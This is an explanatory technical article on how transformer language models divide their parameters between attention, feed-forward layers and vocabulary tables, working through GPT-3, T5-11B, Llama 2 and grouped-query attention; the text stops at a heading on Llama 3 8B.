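# Where a Transformer's Parameters Are, and Why Feed-Forward Layers Hold Most of Them

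## What is counted in a transformer block

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost every large language model is a transformer or a close variant. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it computes a score for every token that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed while the model runs.

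Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in its attention layers, feed-forward layers, and vocabulary tables. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers, which most authors call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each token separately. Vocabulary tables turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. The MLPs typically hold the most weights, about two thirds of those in the attention and feed-forward layers in the classic design. The exact share depends on a few design choices. It also depends on which weights are counted, and for some models that alone changes the share by tens of percentage points.

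### One token's path through the model

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and another to generate the translation. Language models typically drop the encoding stack and use a single stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary item. Each row is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model width (512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). Each attention layer and each MLP takes the token's vector, computes another of the same length and adds the two, so the width between layers stays the same.

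In the attention layer, three matrices turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it takes. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, brings the weighted sum of values back to width d. Several heads do this at once, each with its own, smaller queries. The comparison itself has no parameters, but the computation it requires grows with the length of the text (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*).

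The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. An up matrix widens the vector from d to the hidden width d_ff, a nonlinear function acts on each of the d_ff numbers, and a down matrix narrows the result back to d. In the original transformer, the widths go from 512 to 2,048 and back, and the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. Gated MLPs, which most recent models use, add a gate matrix of the same shape as the up matrix. The layer widens the vector separately with each of these two matrices, applies the nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, call the up matrix "keys" and the down matrix "values" because they treat the MLP as a kind of memory. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

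After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every vocabulary item. This matrix has the same dimensions as the embedding table, and Vaswani and colleagues used a single matrix for both, an arrangement called tying. Many later models keep two separate matrices, which doubles this part of the parameter count.

### From matrices to a formula

A matrix that takes a vector of width a to a vector of width b has a × b weights, one for each pair of an input and an output. For example, if a = 3 and b = 2, the weights might be 2, 0 and −1 for the first output and 1, 1 and 3 for the second, which makes six weights, including the zero. This matrix takes the vector (1, 2, 4) to (−2, 15), since 2·1 + 0·2 − 1·4 = −2 and 1·1 + 1·2 + 3·4 = 15.

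*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, whose smallest version has width 768. Its query, key and value matrices are stored side by side in one 768 by 2,304 matrix, which has 1,769,472 weights, or 3 × 768². Almost all the parameters in a block are in matrices whose sizes are small multiples of d², so it is easiest to count them in units of d².

Six more symbols are enough:

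- m is the expansion ratio, d_ff divided by d.
- g is the number of matrices in the MLP, 2 if it is plain and 3 if it is gated.
- n_h and d_h are the number of query heads and the size of each head.
- q is n_h × d_h divided by d, the combined width of the query heads relative to the model.
- G is the number of query heads that share one key head and one value head. It is 1 if there is no sharing.

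The attention shapes in the table below are those that *TransMLA* (2025) writes out for attention with shared keys and values.

| Matrix | From width | To width | Weights ÷ d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | d | n_h·d_h | q |
| Key | d | n_h·d_h/G | q/G |
| Value | d | n_h·d_h/G | q/G |
| Attention output | n_h·d_h | d | q |
| MLP up | d | d_ff | m |
| MLP gate (gated only) | d | d_ff | m |
| MLP down | d_ff | d | m |

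The four attention rows add up to 2q + 2q/G, or 2q(1 + 1/G). The MLP rows add up to g·m. The MLP share of a block is therefore

MLP share = g·m / (g·m + 2q(1 + 1/G)).

Dividing the MLP's g·m by attention's 2q(1 + 1/G) gives the MLP-to-attention ratio r, and the MLP's share is r/(1 + r). Neither d nor the number of blocks appears in this formula, so a small model and a large one with the same proportions have the same share when only the blocks are counted.

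The formula agrees with the published counts. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give 2d(2d_attn + d_ff) weights per block, where d_attn is q times d. That is the plain, unshared case, 4q + 2m in units of d². Chen and colleagues have the version with shared keys, 2·d·d_h times the sum of query heads and key-value heads. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, covers the gated case. It imagines a model with d = 4,096, a hidden width of four times that, 64 blocks, a vocabulary of 32,000 and no shared keys. Here g·m is 12 and attention is 4, so the MLPs hold 75% of the block weights, and the textbook likewise assigns attention a quarter. (Its total of 16 billion comes from rounding 4,096 down to 4,000. The exact dimensions give 17.4 billion.)

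In most models, q is 1. Chen and colleagues call this an arbitrary choice in the original transformer that later designers kept without needing to. One exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has width 2,880 and 64 query heads of size 64, so q is 4,096/2,880, or about 1.42. Eight key-value heads serve the 64 query heads, so G is 8. Attention then has 3.2d² weights per block, or 0.956 billion over 36 blocks, and the model card lists 0.96 billion. Setting q to 1 would give about 0.67 billion, which is far too low.

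*GQA* (2023), the paper that introduced this kind of sharing, uses G for the number of groups, while the formula uses it for the number of query heads per key-value head. Both are 8 for gpt-oss-120b because it has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the paper's G would be 8 and the formula's would be 4.

Counts of attention parameters sometimes omit the output matrix, one of the four attention matrices. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025) counts only the query, key and value matrices, and so reports a ratio of 8 to 3 between MLP and attention parameters in the classic block. With the output matrix, the ratio is 8 to 4. I see no good reason to leave it out, since it is as much a learned part of the attention layer as the other three.

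### Biases and normalization

The formula leaves out some weights. Many models add a bias, one learned number per output, after each matrix multiplication. All of them also normalize the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, with one or two learned numbers for each of its d entries. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) gives a full count of 12d² + 13d for a block with a plain MLP whose hidden layer is 4d wide. The 13d consists of 4d for the attention biases, 5d for the MLP biases and 4d for two normalizations.

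So the small terms are about 13/(12d) of the large ones, a fraction that shrinks as the model gets wider. At d = 768 it is 0.14%. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives an exact total of 85,056,000 weights for 12 such blocks. The matrices account for 84,934,656 of these, and the remaining 121,344 are again 0.14%. Many newer designs drop the biases, which makes the remainder even smaller. These terms are too few to visibly change the MLP's share.

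### Three totals, three shares

Vocabulary tables can be large. Each has V × d weights, where V is the vocabulary size. A table grows in proportion to d while a block grows with d², so the table makes up the largest share of parameters in narrow models with big vocabularies. The first decision in calculating any component's share is whether to include these tables in the total. The count of non-embedding parameters excludes them, along with any learned table of positions, while the count of all stored parameters includes both.

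Mixture-of-experts models have a third total, active parameters, because they store many alternative MLPs, called experts, but run only a few of them for each token. Active parameters are those used to process one token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) computes them by dividing the MLP weights by the ratio of all experts to experts in use, then adding the attention weights and the output matrix in full, since every token passes through those. gpt-oss-120b runs 4 of its 128 experts, so its active parameters total 114.71/32 + 0.96 + 0.58, or about 5.1 billion out of 116.8 billion stored.

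Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026), in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, trained a pair of small models that show how much this matters. Both store 1.01 billion weights and have a vocabulary of 128,256. One is an ordinary dense model of width 1,536. The other has width 768 and puts 27 experts, two of them active, in four of its nine blocks. Their formula covers every weight down to the normalization, and it reproduces both published totals. The MLP shares follow from it:

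| Model | Non-embedding | All stored | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brogueira and colleagues, dense | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Brogueira and colleagues, with experts | 98% | 79% | 30% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 98% | 70% |

The second model is 98% MLP or 30% MLP, depending on which weights are counted. Its two vocabulary tables hold 197 million weights, a fifth of the stored weights but nearly two thirds of the 302 million counted as active. In gpt-oss-120b the tables are about 1% of the stored weights, so the first two columns are nearly equal and the MLP share changes much only when the count is limited to active weights.

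Reports also differ on which parameters count as "active." OpenAI counts the output matrix but not the input embedding table, because looking up a token only reads one row of the table and involves no multiplication. Brogueira and colleagues count both. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives both figures for its model, a hybrid that also contains Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Of the model's 31.75 billion stored weights, 3.31 billion are active without the input table and 3.75 billion with it. Its active experts, which are MLPs, hold 1.84 billion weights. That is 55% of the first figure and 49% of the second, so whether the MLPs hold a majority of the active weights depends on whether the input table is counted.

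Researchers who predict a model's performance from its size have also disagreed about whether to count the vocabulary tables. Kaplan and colleagues left them out. When they included the tables, performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size; without them, models of different depths fell on one curve, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. *Predictable Scale* (2025) tried both counts on the same data. They fitted the smaller training runs about equally well, but only the count without the tables predicted the result for a 25.1-billion-parameter model. This is decent evidence that a weight in a vocabulary table does not add to performance the way a weight in a block does, so the non-embedding share is the natural one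 for comparing attention with MLPs. Anyone who has to fit the model into memory still needs the total number of stored parameters.

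## How GPT-3's fourfold hidden width gives two-thirds

OpenAI's GPT-3 has the classic proportions, and its published dimensions are enough to account for all of its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports 96 blocks and a width d of 12,288. Each attention layer has 96 heads of size 128, which together are as wide as the model (96 × 128 = 12,288), so q is 1. No heads share keys or values. The MLP is plain, with a hidden width of 4d, or 49,152.

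At this width, d² is about 151 million. The four attention matrices are all d by d, so an attention layer has 4d² weights, or about 604 million. The MLP's up matrix goes from d to 4d and its down matrix goes from 4d back to d, so each has 4d² weights, as many as the whole attention layer. The MLP therefore has 8d² of the block's 12d² weights, or two-thirds.

The last parameters to count are those in the vocabulary and position tables. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues, who also used this tokenizer, give its vocabulary as 50,257 tokens. GPT-3 also has one learned vector for each of the 2,048 positions in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once.

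| Part of GPT-3 | Formula | Weights | Share of all stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 96 × 4d² | 57,982,058,496 | 33.2% |
| MLP matrices | 96 × 8d² | 115,964,116,992 | 66.4% |
| Vocabulary table | 50,257 × d | 617,558,016 | 0.35% |
| Position table | 2,048 × d | 25,165,824 | 0.01% |
| Biases and normalization | 96 × 13d + 2d | 15,360,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | | 174,604,259,328 | 100% |

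The familiar 175 billion is this total rounded up. In an appendix on computing costs, Brown and colleagues list 174,600 million, which matches the table to the last digit they print. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) includes code for counting the weights of models with this design, and for GPT-3's dimensions the code returns exactly the total above. The published figure also indicates that GPT-3 has a single, tied vocabulary table, because a separate output matrix would add 0.62 billion weights and bring the total to 175.2 billion.

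Half of GPT-3's attention layers are sparse, meaning that each token is compared only with nearby tokens. This doesn't change the parameter count, because the comparison itself has no parameters.

### Checking the smaller GPT-3 models

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, all with a hidden width of 4d. The same count matches the published sizes of the other seven only after two corrections to the published dimensions.

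Two of the listed GPT-3 configurations almost certainly contain misprints. The model with 13 billion parameters has a listed width of 5,140, but its 40 heads of size 128 add up to 5,120. A width of 5,120 gives 12.85 billion parameters, exactly the figure in the appendix, while 5,140 gives about 0.1 billion too many. GPT-3 XL has a listed width of 2,048 and 24 heads of size 128. Those heads would have a combined width of 3,072, making q 1.5 and the total 1.52 billion, but the listed total is 1.32 billion, which fits 16 heads. The number of heads matters here because at q = 1.5 the MLP share of the blocks would be 57% instead of 67%.

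In the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models, which has 12 blocks and a width of 768, the token and position embedding tables hold 40 million of the 125 million parameters. The MLPs still have two thirds of the non-embedding parameters, but only 45% of the total. The effect is much larger in Gemma 3 270M, where the vocabulary embeddings have more parameters than the layers.

### The rule N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

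Adding attention's 4d² to the MLP's 8d² gives 12d² per block, and multiplying by the number of blocks gives the usual shortcut for the size of a transformer:

N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues derive the rule from their general count by setting the attention width to d and the hidden width to 4d, which they call standard. The rule gives 173.9 billion for GPT-3, 0.4% below the full total, but it leaves out about a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model.

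The rule can also estimate a model's width from its number of weights and blocks. A model with 174.6 billion weights and 96 blocks should have a width of about √(174.6 billion / 1,152), or 12,311, and GPT-3's actual width is 12,288. Doubling the number of blocks doubles N, while doubling the width quadruples it, so models of very different shapes can have similar sizes. For example, 48 blocks of width 1,600 have 1.47 billion weights, and 6 blocks of width 4,288 have 1.32 billion.

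The coefficient of 12 gives the right model size only if the hidden width is 4d. For a plain MLP with expansion ratio m and ordinary attention, the coefficient is 4 + 2m. A hidden width of 2d gives a coefficient of 8 and an MLP share of 50%, while a hidden width of 8d gives 20 and 80%.

### Where the four came from

The fourfold ratio goes back to the original transformer of 2017, which had a width of 512 and a hidden width of 2,048. Vaswani and colleagues give no reason for the ratio. Both widths are twice as large in their larger model, so the ratio is still four.

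MLPs hold a smaller share of the weights in that first transformer than in GPT-3, even though the expansion ratio is the same. The first transformer has six encoder blocks for the source sentence and six decoder blocks for the translation. An encoder block has one attention layer and one MLP, with 12d² weights in total. A decoder block has one MLP and two attention layers, one that attends to the translation so far and one that attends to the encoded source sentence. It has 16d² weights, half of them in attention. Together, an encoder block and a decoder block have 28d² weights, of which the MLPs have 16d², or 57%. Language models that drop the encoder don't need the second attention layer, so MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in every block.

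Vaswani and colleagues tried other hidden widths, training otherwise identical models on English-to-German translation. The MLP shares in the table below are calculated from the models' dimensions, and the other figures are theirs. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with human ones, so higher is better.

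| Hidden width | Expansion ratio | MLP share, non-embedding | All weights | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 40% | 53 million | 5.12 | 25.4 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 57% | 65 million | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 73% | 90 million | 4.75 | 26.2 |

Wider models did better on both measures, and a ratio of four did not stand out. But the widest model also has 70% more weights than the narrowest, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of size. Other rows of the same experiment suggest that size explains much of the improvement. Cutting the number of blocks in each stack from six to four left 50 million weights and gave a perplexity of 5.19, close to the result of halving the hidden width. At the upper end, widening the MLP helped somewhat more than adding blocks. The model with eight blocks per stack had 80 million weights, a perplexity of 4.88 and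 a BLEU score of 25.5, and both scores were worse than those of the 90-million-weight model with a hidden width of 4,096. If anything, these results favor a ratio above four.

Later designers mostly kept the factor of four anyway. *Hardware Accelerator for Multi-Head Attention and Position-Wise Feed-Forward in the Transformer* (2020) tabulates the dimensions of several early transformers, including BERT-Large, a widely used text encoder with a model width of 1,024 and a hidden width of 4,096. All of them have a hidden width of 4d, and the accelerator's design relies on this ratio. Brown and colleagues say only that they always use a factor of four. They chose the exact dimensions of each GPT-3 model to divide the work efficiently among their processors, and they cite Kaplan and colleagues for the view that the loss is not very sensitive to such choices.

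### T5-11B: sixteen times the ratio, the same share

Google's T5 family of encoder-decoder models is an early exception to the fourfold hidden width. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the largest version, T5-11B, has a width of 1,024 and a hidden width of 65,536, an expansion ratio of 64. With ordinary attention, such a model would have about 96% of its non-embedding parameters in the MLPs.

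T5-11B's attention is far from ordinary, however. It has 128 heads of size 128, with a combined width of 16,384, so q is 16. Each attention layer has 4 × 16 = 64d² weights, and each MLP has 2 × 64 = 128d². That is one part attention to two parts MLP, exactly as in GPT-3. The decoder blocks again have a second attention layer, so the full count is:

- 24 encoder blocks of 192d², or 4.83 billion weights
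- 24 decoder blocks of 256d², or 6.44 billion weights

The total is 11.27 billion parameters, in line with the published "about 11 billion". The MLPs have 6.44 billion, or 57%, the same share as in the 2017 transformer. The intermediate T5-3B has a ratio of 16 and a q of 4, and its MLPs also have 57% of the parameters.

We can therefore infer little about the MLP share from the expansion ratio alone. With a plain MLP and no shared keys, the MLP's share of a block is m / (m + 2q), which depends on the hidden width m relative to the combined width of the heads q. In all these models, m is four times q.

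T5-11B's designers made its hidden width so large because the processors they trained on are most efficient at large, dense matrix multiplications like those in the MLP. This is a sensible reason to make a matrix bigger, but it has nothing to do with what share of a language model's parameters should be in the MLP.

### How much the shape matters at a fixed size

A fair test of the ratio has to hold the number of weights, N, constant, so Kaplan and colleagues adjusted the model width whenever they changed the hidden width. With the number of blocks fixed, reducing the ratio from four to one halves the coefficient from 12 to 6, so the model has to be about 41% wider to keep its size. The MLP share falls from 67% to 33%. At a ratio of eight, the model has to be 23% narrower, and the share is 80%. Varying the ratio in this way moves weights between the MLPs and attention.

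*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. The paper also tested the number of heads and the ratio of width to depth. Changing that ratio by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. The model with 6 blocks of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the one with 48 blocks of width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2.

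A few percent of loss is a bigger difference than it sounds, though. In the same paper, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. At that rate, a model that is 3% worse would need nearly 50% more parameters to catch up. That gap comes from an extreme shape, and moderate changes raise the loss less. But the result is better read as "a wide range of shapes is nearly as good" than as "shape does not matter". *Gemstones* (2025) makes a related criticism, that scaling laws in general treat parameter count as the only dimension of a model's design. It finds these laws sensitive to design decisions, and advises designers who are unsure to make a model too wide rather than too narrow.

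There may also be a lower limit to the ratio, at least for a single MLP. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (Liao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues and a later study both found that MLPs with a hidden layer narrower than the model did worse than conventional ones. Liao and colleagues got around this by replacing each wide MLP with a stack of narrow ones. In their most controlled comparison, every model had 12 blocks of width 768, with 28 million attention weights and 85 million MLP weights. The conventional version, with a hidden width of 3,072, reached a loss of 3.766. Versions with stacks of five to ten MLPs, each with a hidden width of 307 to 614, reached 3.742 to 3.752.

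This is good evidence that an MLP does not have to widen its input at all, but not that MLPs can have a smaller share of the weights. The hidden widths in each stack still add up to about 3,072, four times the model width. Because the MLPs are gated, they have 75% of the weights in every version rather than 67%. *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (2026) does try to save weights. It replaces the usual MLP with a different function that has an expansion ratio of one, on the theory that this function needs less room to unpack the information in a vector.

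Four is therefore a convention. It is one reasonable value in a broad range, and no experiment singled it out. Vaswani and colleagues chose it, it worked, and keeping it did so little harm that few designers had a reason to look further. Later searches for the best division between attention and MLPs, such as the one behind Panda-1B, test the choice more directly. The two-thirds share follows from the factor of four, so it is a convention too. It describes how people built GPT-3 and its relatives, but it is not by itself evidence that predicting text takes twice as many MLP weights as attention weights.

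### Weights and arithmetic

In a dense model, the MLP accounts for two thirds of a block's computation as well as two thirds of its weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A block of 12d² weights therefore requires 24d² operations per token, 16d² of them in the MLP. Training takes about three times as many operations, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many as the forward pass. That makes 6 operations per weight per token. Brown and colleagues multiply this by 174.6 billion weights and 300 billion tokens to estimate that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

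This estimate leaves out the one large computation that involves no weights, the comparison of tokens in attention. Its cost is easy to work out for a single pair of tokens:

1. Multiplying the query of one token with the key of another, over all heads, takes about 2d operations.
2. Adding the other token's value to the weighted sum takes about 2d more.
3. A token looks only at itself and the tokens before it. In a text of n tokens that is n/2 tokens on average, so the cost per token is 4d × n/2, or 2nd.

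The attention scores take 2dn/(24d²) = n/(12d) times as much compute as the operations that use weights. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for total compute implies the same ratio. They left the scores out of their estimates of training compute because d was much larger than n/12 in most of their models.

In GPT-3, at the full 2,048 tokens, the scores take about 50 million operations per token in each block and the weights take about 3.6 billion. The ratio is 2,048 / 147,456, or 1.4%. Because half the layers are sparse, the true figure is lower, but at least 0.7%. Brown and colleagues ignore this part because it is typically less than 10% of the total. That assumption is safe for GPT-3 but less safe for the smallest model in the family, where, at a width of 768 and with full attention in every layer, the scores would add 22% to the work done with the blocks' weights.

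The computation per token for attention scores grows with the length of the text, while the computation per token for the weights stays the same. The two are equal when the length n is 12d, which is 147,456 tokens for GPT-3's dimensions. GPT-3 could not process a text that long, but a model of the same shape with a longer window and full attention would divide its computation as follows.

| Context length (tokens) | Score work relative to weight work | MLP share of block computation |
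|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.4% | 66% |
| 16,384 | 11% | 60% |
| 73,728 | 50% | 44% |
| 147,456 | 100% | 33% |
| 1,048,576 | 711% | 8% |

The MLP share of the block weights is 67% in every row. At a million tokens, the MLPs would still have two thirds of those weights but do less than a tenth of the computation. Only the position table, if the model has one, needs more weights for a longer context window. At 147,456 tokens, that table would have 12d² weights, as many as one block.

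Some sources count twice as much computation for the scores. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) arrives at n/(6d), which would be 2.8% for GPT-3 and would put the crossover at 73,728 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that this count includes the comparisons of each token with later tokens, which a language model masks out. *CWM* (2025) leaves them out, which halves the figure, as in the calculation above. Which figure is closer to the actual computation depends on whether the software skips the masked comparisons or computes and discards them.

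The higher figure also applies to the last token of a text, which attends to all n tokens rather than n/2. When a model of GPT-3's shape writes one token at a time, the scores therefore take more computation than the weights after about 74,000 tokens. The crossover at 147,000 is for the average token in a text of that length.

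## Gated MLPs and shared keys in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Since GPT-3, designers have commonly added a third matrix to the transformer's MLP and let several attention heads share keys and values. Both changes affect the parameter count. Meta's Llama 2 7B has only the third matrix, and its designers made the MLP narrower to compensate, so its MLPs still hold two thirds of the non-embedding weights. Llama 3 8B has the third matrix, shared keys and values, and a wider MLP, and its MLPs hold 81% of the non-embedding weights.

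### How a gated MLP works

Most models up to GPT-3 had two matrices in each MLP, while more recent ones have three, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025). The three-matrix version comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who tried several forms of it. The most widely used is SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here x is the token's vector, W is the gate matrix, V is the up matrix, W₂ is the down matrix, and ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. As in any gated MLP, W and V each widen x from d to d_ff numbers, and W₂ narrows the product of their outputs back to d. SwiGLU applies Swish to the output of W before the multiplication. Swish is the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

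Suppose the up matrix produces a 3 at some position in the hidden layer. If the gate matrix produces a 2 there, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the gate matrix produces −4, Swish turns it into −0.07 and the product is −0.22, close to zero. Each hidden number in a gated MLP therefore depends on two learned projections of the token's vector, instead of one as in a plain MLP.

### Why the hidden width became 8d/3

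At a hidden width of 4d, each of the three matrices has 4d² weights. The MLP would grow from 8d² to 12d², and any improvement might simply come from its larger size. Shazeer therefore looked for the hidden width at which three matrices have as many weights as the original two:

3 × d × d_ff = 8d², so d_ff = 8d/3

This is two thirds of 4d. Shazeer tested it on the base version of T5, which has 12 encoder and 12 decoder blocks of width 768, and reduced the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048. Every model trained for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text. The table lists the log perplexity on text outside the training set, so lower is better.

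| Function in the MLP | Plain, width 3,072 | Gated, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (negatives become zero) | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

Every gated version did better than every plain one. The multiplication seems to matter more than the choice of function, since Swish without a gate was slightly worse than ReLU, and a gated MLP with no other nonlinear function still beat all the plain ones. Replacing the ReLU baseline with SwiGLU lowered perplexity from about 5.35 to 5.13, or 4%, with no extra weights.

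These are single runs, but repeated shorter runs suggest the difference is real. After 65,536 steps, the ReLU model averaged 1.997 and the SwiGLU model 1.944, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.010. The gains on language-understanding tests are less certain. SwiGLU raised the average score from 83.80 to 84.36 on GLUE and from 72.76 to 74.56 on the harder SuperGLUE. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, exact matches rose only from 83.18% to 83.42%, which is within the variation between runs.

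Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Developers adopted SwiGLU anyway, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families all use it. Researchers still use the 8d/3 rule to compare plain and gated MLPs at equal size, as in *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026).

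### Llama 2 7B: a third matrix, the same share

Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks of width 4,096. The rule gives a hidden width of 10,923, and the actual width is 11,008, the next multiple of 256. *QiMeng-Attention* (2025), a paper on generating attention software, lists 32 query heads and 32 key-value heads, each of size 128. Together the query heads are as wide as the model, and none of them share keys.

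Each block's MLP therefore has 3 × (11,008/4,096)d² ≈ 8.06d² weights, and its attention has 4d². MLPs hold 66.8% of the block weights, compared with 66.7% in GPT-3. Over 32 blocks, the MLPs have 4.33 billion weights and attention has 2.15 billion. Two separate vocabulary tables of 32,000 rows add 0.26 billion, for a total of 6.74 billion, rounded to "7B" in the model's name. The MLPs hold 64% of that total.

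The expansion ratio fell from 4 to 2.69, but the feed-forward layers' share of parameters did not change. As with T5-11B, the ratio alone does not reliably indicate that share.

### What attention heads share, and why

Designers began sharing keys and values to make models faster, and the smaller parameter count was a side effect. A model generates one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. Those keys and their values do not change, so the software computes them once and keeps them in memory in a key-value cache.

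The cache grows with every token. In Llama 2 7B, each token adds one key and one value of size 128 for each of 32 heads in each of 32 blocks, or 262,144 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for one text that fills the window of 4,096 tokens takes up 2.1 gigabytes. A server that handles many texts at once needs a separate cache for each, although all of them use the same weights. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of more than 500 billion parameters whose heads do not share keys and values. With 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each, its cache takes up three terabytes, three times as much as the weights.

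The processor also has to read the cache from memory for every new token. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) calculated that the amount of memory read per arithmetic operation grows as n/d + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, d is the model's width, and b is the number of texts processed together. Modern chips can calculate up to about a hundred times faster than they can read from memory, so a ratio near 1 leaves them mostly idle. Processing more texts together reduces 1/b but not n/d.

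His solution was multi-query attention, in which every head keeps its own queries but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and one set of values. The cache and the n/d term both shrink by a factor equal to the number of heads. Grouped-query attention, from *GQA*, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values.

The key and value matrices shrink along with the cache, because they have fewer keys and values to produce. The query and output matrices stay the same. For heads that are together as wide as the model, the formula 2q(1 + 1/G) gives these counts for attention:

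- 4d² with no sharing
- 2.5d² with four query heads per key-value head
- 2.25d² with eight

More sharing brings the count closer to 2d² but never below it.

### Where the saved weights went

In his 2019 experiments, Shazeer widened the MLPs to offset the weights saved by sharing keys and values, so each model stayed the same size as its baseline. Both baselines had a width of 1,024 and eight heads. He widened the hidden layers from 4,096 to 5,440 in the translation model, which had 211 million parameters, and from 8,192 to 9,088 in the language model, which had 192 million.

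The wider MLPs add exactly as many weights as multi-query attention removes. With eight heads, multi-query attention saves 1.75d² weights per attention layer. The translation model has 18 attention layers, so it saves 33,030,144 weights, and widening its 12 plain MLPs by 1,344 adds the same number. The MLPs' share of block weights rises from 57% to 76% in the translation model and from 80% to 89% in the language model.

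Shazeer found that multi-query attention cut the translation model's decoder time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Quality fell slightly, with the language model's perplexity rising from 29.9 to 30.2 and the translation model's BLEU score on the development set falling from 26.7 to 26.5. He also tried using fewer or smaller heads instead, which left attention with only 0.5d² weights per layer and allowed even wider MLPs. Despite the wider MLPs, these models did clearly worse, with perplexities of 30.9 to 31.2 in the language experiment.

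In the GQA experiments, researchers instead converted an existing model, T5-XXL. They averaged the key matrices within each group of heads, did the same for the value matrices, and then trained the model for another 5% of its original number of steps.

| T5-XXL version | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Eight key-value heads | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| One key-value head | 0.24 | 46.6 |

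Eight key-value heads gave nearly all of the speedup with almost no loss of quality. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the architectures of open models, calls grouped-query attention the standard replacement for multi-head attention. But the first OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, do not share keys, and DeepSeek's models compress keys and values instead.

Meta adopted grouped-query attention for the two largest Llama 2 models, with 34 and 70 billion parameters, after testing it in a 30-billion-parameter model. To keep the test models similar in size, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, multiplied the feed-forward hidden width by 1.33 for multi-query attention and by 1.3 for grouped-query attention. The grouped-query model matched the multi-head baseline on most tasks and was better than the multi-query model on average.

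The comparison probably favors shared keys a little. If the baseline's MLPs had the usual 8d² weights, multi-query attention would save at most 2d², enough to widen the MLPs by 25% without enlarging the block. Widening them by 30% or 33% makes each block 5% or 6% larger than the baseline's. Grouped-query attention is still a reasonable choice, because any loss in quality that so few extra weights could hide is small compared with the gain in generation speed.

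Designers can also use the saved weights elsewhere. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) describes researchers who added layers or query heads instead. For a block with an 8d² MLP and eight query heads per key-value head, the choice changes the MLP share considerably:

- Widening the MLP gives 81%.
- Adding more blocks of the same kind gives 78%.
- Adding query heads until attention is back at 4d² gives 67%, the share without any sharing.

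### Counting Llama 3 8B

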